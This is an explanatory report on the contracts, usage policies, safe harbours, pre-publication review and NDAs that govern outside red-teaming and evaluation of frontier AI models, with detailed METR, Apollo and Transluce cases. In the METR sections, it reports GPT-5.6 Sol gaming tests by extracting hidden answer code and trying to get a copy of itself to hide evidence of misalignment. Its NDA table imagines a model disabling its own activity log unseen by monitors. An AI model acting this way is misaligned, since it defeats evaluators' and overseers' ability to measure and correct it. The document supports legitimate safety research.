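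Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or close their account, on suspicion alone of a usage policy violation. Its commercial terms exclude liability for a customer's losses from a suspension, including lost data. The company advises research programmes with many members to share one account, so one student's jailbreaking study could cause the whole group to lose access. Opening a second account for the risky work may not solve this, because Anthropic also bans using multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around its safeguards. It would be safer for the group to ask Anthropic to approve a separate account first.

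OpenAI can likewise suspend a customer that breaches its policies. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, and customers can appeal. Under the May 2025 agreement, prompts and outputs that breach the restrictions count as "Abusive Customer Content", a definition that could easily cover a red team's transcripts. OpenAI may keep this content after the contract ends. If it has suspended or terminated the customer's access, it may also share information about the content where reasonably necessary to prevent harm.

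A lab that breaches the agreement could also face a claim for damages. The agreement generally caps a customer's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which could be nothing for a lab on free credits. But the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that deliberate jailbreaking qualifies. This risk is an interpretation of the contract, and Longpre and colleagues name no developer that has sued a researcher for testing a generative model.

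A credit applicant's close collaborator inside Anthropic can request an exemption for them. If Anthropic approves it, the company labels the account as exempt. Researchers who focus on jailbreaking can instead apply to Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which pays people for finding ways past the safeguards.

Requiring an employee's help favours researchers with contacts at Anthropic, even if the company doesn't intend it, and a persistent critic is less likely than most to have a close collaborator there. It also gives the company some influence over the study, because the exemption depends on an employee who may well be a co-author. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to its programmes, though they rely on informal conversations. In Anthropic's defence, an employee who knows the work can easily vouch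 for it, but a university ethics board or an outside referee could do much the same for researchers without contacts there.

The bounty is fairer to researchers without contacts at Anthropic, but it covers less research. It suits attempts to break a safeguard but not studies of bias or deception that need many harmful prompts. Its rules may also restrict publication, so participants have reason to check them. Anthropic has since added verification programmes for cyber security and the life sciences, through which eligible users can apply for adjusted safeguards. Contacts therefore matter less in those two fields, but the programmes do not give general permission to jailbreak models.

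### The safe-harbour proposal

The paper by Longpre and colleagues is the main proposal for protecting researchers who have no such permission. It compares seven developers' policies as of early 2024, covering access, bug bounties and safe harbours. It also examines whether each company explained how it enforced its rules, told users why it had acted against them and allowed appeals.

| Developer | Safe harbour in 2024 | Explained enforcement | Gave reasons | Allowed appeals |
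|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress tests but made no legal promise | No | No | No |

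The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. It withholds most details to protect the researchers but describes one case. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, investigated whether Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

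These accounts show that suspensions happened, but not how often. They come from researchers who went ahead with their work, so they leave out anyone the terms had already discouraged. The paper also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by six of the same authors, goes further, stating that companies often block research by "suspending researchers who report flaws". The paper's anonymous cases do not establish that anyone was suspended for reporting a flaw.

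There is better evidence that the restrictions deter researchers from some kinds of work. In discussions with the authors, colleagues described picking milder attacks or sharing sensitive findings only with personal contacts. Much of the testing focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download them and run them without an account that a company could suspend. If that pattern is general, the public learns less about closed models than about open ones.

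One of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the terms that forbid the tests and treat the research as authorised under US computer-crime law. Unlike Anthropic and Meta in 2024, the developer could not keep the final say over what counts as good faith. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, which would delay the publication of some findings.

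A developer that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so the paper also proposes a technical safe harbour. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and it could not limit research because the results might hurt its interests. The paper describes two ways to do this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans, and the developer would check the register when its systems flagged an account. A researcher who was still suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days.

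The main objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. The authors accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour. They reply that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose it. They also point out that terms of service deter honest researchers more than criminals, who investigate the same weaknesses anyway.

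Judging good faith afterwards works well for the legal promise, because a court can examine what the researcher did. It is less convincing for keeping accounts open, because a later finding of bad faith cannot take back instructions for a weapon. Advance approval by a university solves much of that problem, but it excludes independent researchers unless an institution will sponsor them. The most dangerous biological and chemical tests could stay under separate controls without affecting studies of bias or bad medical advice. The paper calls for more evidence on the trade-off.

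### Which developers offer protection in 2026

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors found the scope unclear. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they named OpenAI and Cohere as partial exceptions to the general lack of protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

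OpenAI and Anthropic have not closed that gap in their current usage policies. OpenAI's 2024 promise is hard to reconcile with its ban on unsolicited safety testing, so an academic should ask the company whether the promise still applies and which document takes precedence. Anthropic relies on individual authorisation, its bounty and the two verification programmes. Davidson and colleagues found that Google, DeepSeek and xAI all banned "platform abuse" in November 2025, a term companies often use to cover breaching guardrails. Cohere's 2024 permission for stress tests was unusually open, but it required immediate reporting of harmful outputs and gave no explicit protection from a lawsuit.

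Companies can now adopt a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced the text in January. CyberScoop adds that it covers AI safety as well as security. The text protects only research on the adopting company's own systems. HackerOne warns that withholding findings until someone pays, or copying a model to build a competitor, may not count as good faith. It is unclear which AI developers, if any, have adopted the text.

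Most red-teamers therefore still need individual permission, so the developer can refuse a study it dislikes. A lab that gets permission should ask for a letter listing the accounts, methods and kinds of harmful output covered, and for notice before any suspension. It should also save its transcripts on its own machines as it works.

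## Review of findings before publication

A funding contract may require a lab to show its paper to the developer before anyone else reads it. "Review" can mean anything from a courtesy copy to a veto, so the researcher needs to find out who makes the final decision, on what grounds the developer may object, how long it has to do so, and what happens if it doesn't respond.

### Research that needs no review

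OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* allows ordinary users of the API to publish research about it without approval. OpenAI welcomes such papers because it thinks outsiders should be able to evaluate its products, "especially to understand and improve potential weaknesses". It does not ask to see manuscripts and sets no waiting period.

OpenAI asks researchers to report safety and security problems "immediately" through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program, which is the closest the policy comes to review before publication. The policy does not attach an embargo to those reports. Under this policy alone, a lab could report a new jailbreak and publish it the same day, although the disclosure programme may have stricter rules and many security researchers would consider same-day publication reckless.

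OpenAI is stricter about examples. It tells people who post outputs on social media to leave out anything that breaks its content policy or "may offend others", and a paper on racist outputs almost has to quote some. But that rule is separate from the passage on research. The policy's sample acknowledgement for authors also still mentions GPT-3, a model from 2020, so OpenAI probably did not write the rule for today's safety papers.

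All this applies to models that anyone can use. A lab that wants access to an unreleased model, a model's full reasoning or a company's internal records normally has to sign a separate agreement, and review clauses usually appear in those agreements.

### From notice to approval

The table lists the main kinds of review from weakest to strongest. It gives their usual meanings, which a particular contract can change.

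| Kind of review | Who decides | Grounds for objecting | Deadline | If the developer does not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The author | None that bind the author | A set number of days before publication | The author publishes |
| Comment | The author, after reading the comments | Any, but the author can reject them | The end of the comment period | The author publishes |
| Delay | The author decides the content; the developer can postpone the date | A patent application or an unfixed flaw | The end of the agreed delay | The author publishes when the period ends |
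| Redaction | The developer for defined information, the author for the rest | The information fits the definition | Whatever the contract sets | Depends on the wording |
| Approval | The developer | Any, unless the contract limits them | Often none | The author cannot publish |

METR sent the participating companies a draft of its Frontier Risk Report one week before publication. It told them that it was not asking for approval, although they had a separate right to redact non-public information. It then made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. A week gives a company time to point out a wrong number or prepare a press statement.

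The effect of a developer's right to comment depends largely on the verb in the contract. An author who must "consider" comments can reject them all, but one who must "resolve" them may be unable to finish the paper for as long as the developer keeps sending more.

A right to delay publication affects only its date. Companies that sponsor university science often want this right because, in many countries, publishing an invention before filing a patent application can destroy the right to patent it. University rules usually limit the delay. A measurement of how often a model lies is unlikely to be patentable, so in safety research a developer is more likely to want time to fix a flaw. The contract should then say who decides when the flaw is fixed. Engineers can often patch a faulty login page within days, but they tend to reduce a model's weakness to jailbreaks gradually and may never remove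 it. A clause that delays a paper "until the issue is resolved" could therefore delay it for years, unless the contract adds "or for 90 days, whichever is shorter".

The strength of a redaction right depends on what the developer may remove. If the contract lists the protected information, such as customer data or details of training methods, the author can predict what will be published. If it covers "any non-public information", the developer can remove almost everything the author learned through the arrangement. The author also needs permission to mark where text was removed, or readers will assume the text is complete.

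The supplier terms that OpenAI published require an assessor to get approval "in writing" before publishing, so an unanswered email blocks publication just as a refusal would. An author can ask for a clause that treats the developer as having consented if it does not object within, say, 14 days.

### METR's evaluations of OpenAI models

METR has been unusually open about working under an approval right. It evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, under an NDA that required OpenAI to approve its posts. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work.

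In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol post, METR reports an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property problems, "rather than approving conclusions about safety or risk". METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change that it considered problematic. It was free to publish the parts that relied only on information that is now public, but it says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had attached a nearly identical footnote to its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report seven months earlier.

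METR names OpenAI's "comms and legal team" as the reviewers. Lawyers are an obvious choice to check for trade secrets, but communications staff also look after the company's reputation. METR does not explain what the communications staff checked, and they may only have coordinated the announcement.

OpenAI's right to block conclusions could have applied to METR's main finding about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, but the model often cheated. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it considered none of its figures robust. It therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores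 from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion, or a warning if the scores had been worse.

OpenAI did approve some unflattering material. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also disclosed incidents inside OpenAI in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had told METR about these incidents and could probably have kept them out of the post. But METR presented their detection as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's monitoring, which made the disclosure easier for the company to accept.

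For GPT-5, METR has said what it removed. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong:

- additional details and specific language about the "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some additional context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025

Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

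The most important item on that list is the checklist, which contained assumptions that METR asked OpenAI to confirm because outside testing could not settle them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR could therefore publish its conclusion unchanged, but without some of the detail behind it.

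The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report shows what readers can and cannot check after this kind of review. METR printed a table of five key assumptions with a summary of what OpenAI had said about each. Four of the summaries are informative. For example, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. For the fifth assumption, that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, METR writes only that OpenAI shared confidential information. Readers can follow the public extrapolation, which gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes, but they cannot see the confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. METR had not independently verified any of OpenAI's statements.

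METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of that report on 14 November 2025 and published the report on 19 November, so OpenAI's review took at most five days. METR does not mention a deadline for OpenAI's reply or what would happen if OpenAI did not reply, so a slower review could have delayed publication unless the unpublished NDA sets a limit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic and METR review each other's work on Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. It gives METR the unredacted text, and METR writes a critique that covers both the argument and the redactions. Anthropic reviews the critique before METR publishes it.

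METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out four criteria for judging the redactions:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with Anthropic's public reasons
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency
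- **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

In the pilot, METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about differences in capability between its models. Anthropic then added some details to the public version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, applied the same criteria to five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR concluded that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public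 understanding, but that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside.

These judgements give readers an informed outsider's view of text they cannot see, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other information that it shared privately. This problem was larger in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, because Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. A developer could therefore avoid criticism of its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report instead of redacting it.

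Under a mutual NDA, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's March and May reviews. It could also veto them entirely, which METR attributes to the process still being a pilot. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions, and Anthropic allowed it to announce that a review was under way. That permission provides some protection against a secret veto, because outsiders can ask what happened if an announced review never appears. METR says it wants future publication review to cover redactions only.

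Anthropic's review in March led METR to rephrase one minor criticism that revealed too much about changes in training between two models. In May, Anthropic made no redactions, even though the critique was harsher. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%". Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one participant had not directly answered the question.

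METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. The May review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would let METR call the company's evidence inadequate, but not that it would let METR call a model dangerous.

METR has also let readers see how a developer's response changes its critique. After Anthropic corrected its sabotage report in March, some of METR's criticisms no longer applied, so the revised review listed two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. METR published both versions and recommended the earlier one, which covered the report as METR first received it. It did the same in May. For the 2025 pilot, it had published only the final review, with a note that significant issues had fallen from six to three.

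Such changes can make both documents more accurate. During the pilot, for example, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

METR worked with Anthropic under several arrangements later in 2026. METR (2026) drafted a September summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and safety. Because METR had to approve the final text, it did not have to endorse a statement it thought false, but readers cannot tell what Anthropic changed.

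Anthropic still had a veto in October, when it reviewed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a critique. By November, it had a right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

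| Subject and date of METR's publication | Developer's right | What METR says changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Approval | Checklist details, reasoning extracts and context removed |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Publication review under an NDA | Nothing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approval | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Veto and redaction | One minor issue rephrased |
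| Anthropic's automated research section, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Minor changes to wording and method |
| AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

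Anthropic removed the most when it no longer had a veto, probably because METR had seen more sensitive material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement, but the redactions made it harder for readers to judge who was right.

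### The case for review and the effect of an unused veto

Developers have good reasons to read a manuscript before publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. It argues that evaluators can study this material privately and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure. Without that check, companies would probably share less, and outsiders might never have learned about the incidents in the GPT-5.6 Sol post.

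Developers' reasons for reviewing findings before publication do not all justify the same power. A right to redact protects trade secrets and dangerous details, a short delay gives engineers time to fix a flaw, and a right to comment is enough to correct mistakes. None of these purposes normally requires a right to approve the conclusions. The difficult case is a conclusion that itself reveals a secret, such as a statement that a company has found a much cheaper way to train its models. A well-defined redaction right could cover that statement without giving the developer control over the rest of the paper.

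A developer might still insist on approval during an early trial, because its lawyers cannot foresee everything an evaluator might learn. METR supported the OpenAI arrangement partly because it allowed both sides to try evaluations without the "additional friction" of formal oversight. Anthropic's move from a veto to a redaction right suggests a company may accept less control as it gains experience. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary veto, but the contract should say when the veto expires.

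The main objection to a veto is that it can affect a paper even if the developer never uses it. An author who expects the developer to object to a claim may leave it out of the draft, and the omission will not appear in any list of redactions. METR's statement that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions does not rule out such self-censorship. METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report, even though no company could veto it. Removing a veto would therefore reduce the pressure on an evaluator but not end it.

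METR is better placed than most groups to resist that pressure. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It also warned readers about OpenAI's legal power in posts that OpenAI had to approve. But it depends on developers for early access and uses significant amounts of free tokens. A small university lab whose only sponsor is the developer would have more to lose from a dispute.

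METR's record is fairly good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic did not use their approval rights to change the conclusions of a prominent evaluator. It is much weaker evidence about how they would treat an unknown lab, or a finding that a model was too dangerous to release. METR mostly agreed with the companies that the immediate risk was low, so neither had a strong reason to use its veto.

Review can also weaken a finding that the developer allows to be published. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against relying on "opaque judgment" while the science of assessing whether humans could lose control of AI is still young. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. For example, METR wrote of the November assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly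 uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they could not see it.

### Why an informal promise is weaker than a contractual limit

OpenAI's informal understanding with METR may have worked just as a written limit would have, as long as OpenAI kept to it. But if OpenAI changed its mind, an unrestricted approval right would generally let it refuse permission without breaching the contract, while METR would risk a breach by publishing anyway. A contract that limited review to confidentiality would give OpenAI no right to object to a conclusion for other reasons, so METR could publish it.

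An informal promise to limit the review depends on the people who made it. A safety researcher at the company may agree to a narrow review and then leave, and a new lawyer may read only the signed contract. If that contract contains an "entire agreement" clause, as OpenAI's standard terms do, the clause may override the earlier promise.

The limits of the promise may also be unclear. Suppose an evaluator learns from internal records that a model has repeatedly hidden its mistakes from staff. The evaluator may consider this a conclusion about safety, and the company may consider it confidential information. Under METR's account of its understanding with OpenAI, both could claim to be acting in good faith. A contract could prevent the dispute if it defined what the company may remove and barred it from blocking a general conclusion merely because the evidence is confidential.

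The informal understanding still has some value. OpenAI approved METR's public posts describing it, so ignoring it would damage the company's reputation. In some legal systems, a court may also enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. But a court case could take months or years, and the public would be using the model without the warning in the meantime.

A company that intends to check only for confidentiality should be able to put that in the contract. The clause would limit removals to information defined in the contract, set a deadline for the review, treat no reply by then as consent, and let the author mark each removal. If the company worries that a conclusion would reveal too much, the author could agree to publish it in more general terms and state that some of the evidence is missing.

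## Confidentiality terms for access to unreleased models and internal records

Almost anyone who wants to test an unreleased model or read a company's internal records has to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). An NDA applies to everything the researcher learns from the developer, including in casual conversation, whereas a review clause applies only to a manuscript. An NDA can also bind the researcher for years after the paper appears.

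Researchers who don't need access to unreleased models or internal records can usually avoid signing an NDA. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from 2025, all of DeepSeek and Qwen models, that had no company involvement. METR didn't need permission to test those models because anyone can download them.

### How an NDA works

Developers have both a legal and a commercial reason to insist on NDAs. In the US and many other countries, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that showed outsiders its training records without an NDA could weaken its trade secret protection for those records.

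Few of these contracts are public. METR (2026) describes the NDA for its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation only as "standard", so ordinary commercial practice is the best guide to what such a contract contains.

An NDA may define confidential information narrowly, as only the material that the developer has marked confidential, or broadly, as anything a reasonable person would take to be confidential, whether written, spoken or shown on a screen. Under a broad definition, the researcher has to guess what is covered. OpenAI's published supplier terms also cover the outputs of unreleased models, so an outside lab's results can be OpenAI's confidential information even if the lab wrote the tests.

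The researcher promises not to disclose this information and to use it only for the agreed purpose. The limit on use is easy to overlook. For example, a researcher might learn from a developer's records that a certain phrase in a prompt makes an unreleased model behave better. If the researcher later tries the phrase on a rival developer's public model, that may breach the NDA even if nothing is published.

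Most NDAs make exceptions for information that:

- is already public, through no fault of the researcher
- the researcher already had
- the researcher lawfully gets from someone who was free to share it
- the researcher works out independently, without using the confidential material

The exception for independent work matters most to a lab that tests both public and unreleased models, but the lab will often have to prove that its work qualifies. Dated notes or a study plan registered before the NDA would help. Having different people test the public and unreleased models would help more, though a small lab may have only one student who can run the tests.

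The exception for public information does not always cover confirming a leak, because confirmation can disclose something new. If a newspaper reports that a developer's next model hides its reasoning, anyone can repeat the story, but an evaluator who has seen the model and confirms the story reveals that it is true.

An NDA also sets how long the duty of secrecy lasts. Two to five years is common for ordinary business information, while trade secrets often stay protected for as long as they remain secret. Developers replace models within months, so even a two-year duty can outlast any public interest in the finding. OpenAI's supplier terms instead tie the secrecy of a model's outputs to the model's release. This works well if the model comes out on schedule, but if OpenAI cancels the release or keeps the model for internal use, the outside lab needs OpenAI's permission to publish, however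 much time has passed. A lab could ask for the right to publish on release or after 12 months, whichever comes first.

Many NDAs extend the definition of confidential information to notes, analyses and summaries that "contain or reflect" it. This is often the wording that matters most for an unfavourable finding. Read literally, it covers a researcher's conclusion that a model is unsafe, even if the researcher reveals no secret fact, because the conclusion is an analysis that reflects the test results.

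The table applies these rules to an imaginary evaluator who finds that an unreleased model switched off its own activity log in some tests.

| What the evaluator wants to publish | Likely position under a broad NDA | Term to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "The model switched off its log in 7 of 200 tests" | Confidential until release, if the definition covers outputs | A fixed date after which the evaluator can publish |
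| "The company's monitor missed five of the seven" | Confidential, because it comes from internal records | Permission to describe the failure in general terms |
| "The evidence does not support the company's safety claim" | Confidential, if the definition covers analyses | An explicit exception for conclusions about safety |
| "We cannot publish all our evidence" | Possibly confidential, if the contract's own terms are secret | A right to state conditions |
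| "An older public model does the same thing" | Allowed, if the evaluator found it independently | No new term, but dated records of the earlier work |

If a researcher breaches an NDA, the developer can usually claim damages. NDAs also commonly state that a breach would cause "irreparable harm", which helps the developer ask a court to block publication. Many require researchers to return or destroy confidential material when the agreement ends, so those who expect a dispute over their results should negotiate the right to keep an archived copy.

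Careful evaluators add their own restrictions. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to each other. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them not to confirm that it lacks access to something, since outsiders could work out by elimination what it does have access to. It also warns them not to bet on prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of.

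These precautions protect the access METR's work depends on, but they also limit what its staff say about AI companies. METR tells them to base such comments only on public information and, outside official communications, to avoid blanket statements such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". A general denial from someone with inside knowledge would reveal something. Some of the best-informed people in the field therefore have to be vague in public, even about matters that contracts may not cover. Secrecy inside METR also prevents colleagues who can't see a model's answers from checking how the team interpreted them.

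Evaluators also have secrets, mainly their unpublished test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations have to protect both sides' private information, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do so. Such methods might let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, which would make part of the NDA unnecessary. They would help much less with internal records and interviews, because an evaluator has to read the records and hear the answers.

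### The embedded agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment of models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team such access. OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

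The table compares the terms as the parties and press reports describe them, since the contracts are not public. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| Term | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months | — | Six people |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | METR: records from one large training run. Goodfire: the internal workings of models | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems |
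| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing | — | METR takes none; Goodfire's terms unconfirmed | None, but free tokens |
| Staff approval | OpenAI approves each person | — | — | — |
| Talks with employees | — | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | — | About 15 interviews for the November assessment |
| Redaction | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Narrow redactions; no veto |
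| Publication delay | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | — |
| Appeal | OpenAI executives and a board committee | — | — | — |
| Right to state conditions | Yes, including refused requests for access | Yes, including redactions and refused attestations | — | Yes, including whether findings depend on redacted material |

#### Transluce at OpenAI

Transluce can ask for more access during its review of OpenAI's internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The nonprofit will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests. But the pilot lasts only six weeks, so a slow answer could hurt the review as much as a refusal.

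OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for a company giving outsiders access to its systems. "Conflicts of interest" is the most open to interpretation, and an assessor would be wise to ask for written reasons if a developer rejects someone known for criticising it.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has a larger effect on what the public can learn. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its testers far more often than any released model, it could not publish the result. It could state that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers would not know whether the missing evidence was alarming or reassuring.

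OpenAI has an interest in keeping unreleased work from competitors, and customers cannot use an internal-only model anyway. But a developer's own staff and automated systems may use such a model for months, and harm could begin during that use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". In Transluce's pilot, the ban covers some of the evidence most relevant to that focus.

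The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a safeguard because managers cannot keep a bad result from the people who oversee them. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions if OpenAI's executives don't settle them, and Transluce can approach it directly. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and the terms Transluce has published don't require it to act on a finding or tell the public about it.

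Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for broader access for a second. This gives it a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict with OpenAI, even though it takes no fee.

#### Apollo Research and attestation

Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. It will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect the behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

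This is the most direct protection for critical findings in any of the published embedded terms, but it is limited. Almost all the evidence for an unfavourable finding about an internal model will be confidential, so OpenAI could have it removed on ordinary confidentiality grounds, and outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI also wanted to avoid embarrassment. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It is less clear what happens if Apollo rejects a redaction request. Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI may "request" redactions, but Transluce also lists this among its "restrictions", which suggests that OpenAI has the final say.

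Under the pilot's terms, Apollo's staff cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is correct.

For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system had failed for two weeks. If Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, it would not need OpenAI's attestation, and the finding would be subject only to the usual redactions. If Apollo had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI, which could confirm the failure, correct the account or decline. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

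The rule has some merit because an engineer may be repeating a rumour or may have misunderstood another team's work, while a formal statement puts the company's reputation behind the facts. It also lets employees talk more freely, because a stray remark will not appear in a public report. But it lets OpenAI block a true but damaging account that Apollo has no other way to prove. A refusal would warn readers only if Apollo could name the subject, for example by writing "OpenAI declined to confirm whether its monitors worked throughout the period" rather than "OpenAI declined one attestation". An assessor that accepts such a rule should ask for permission to name the subject and for a deadline, after which it can report that the company has not replied.

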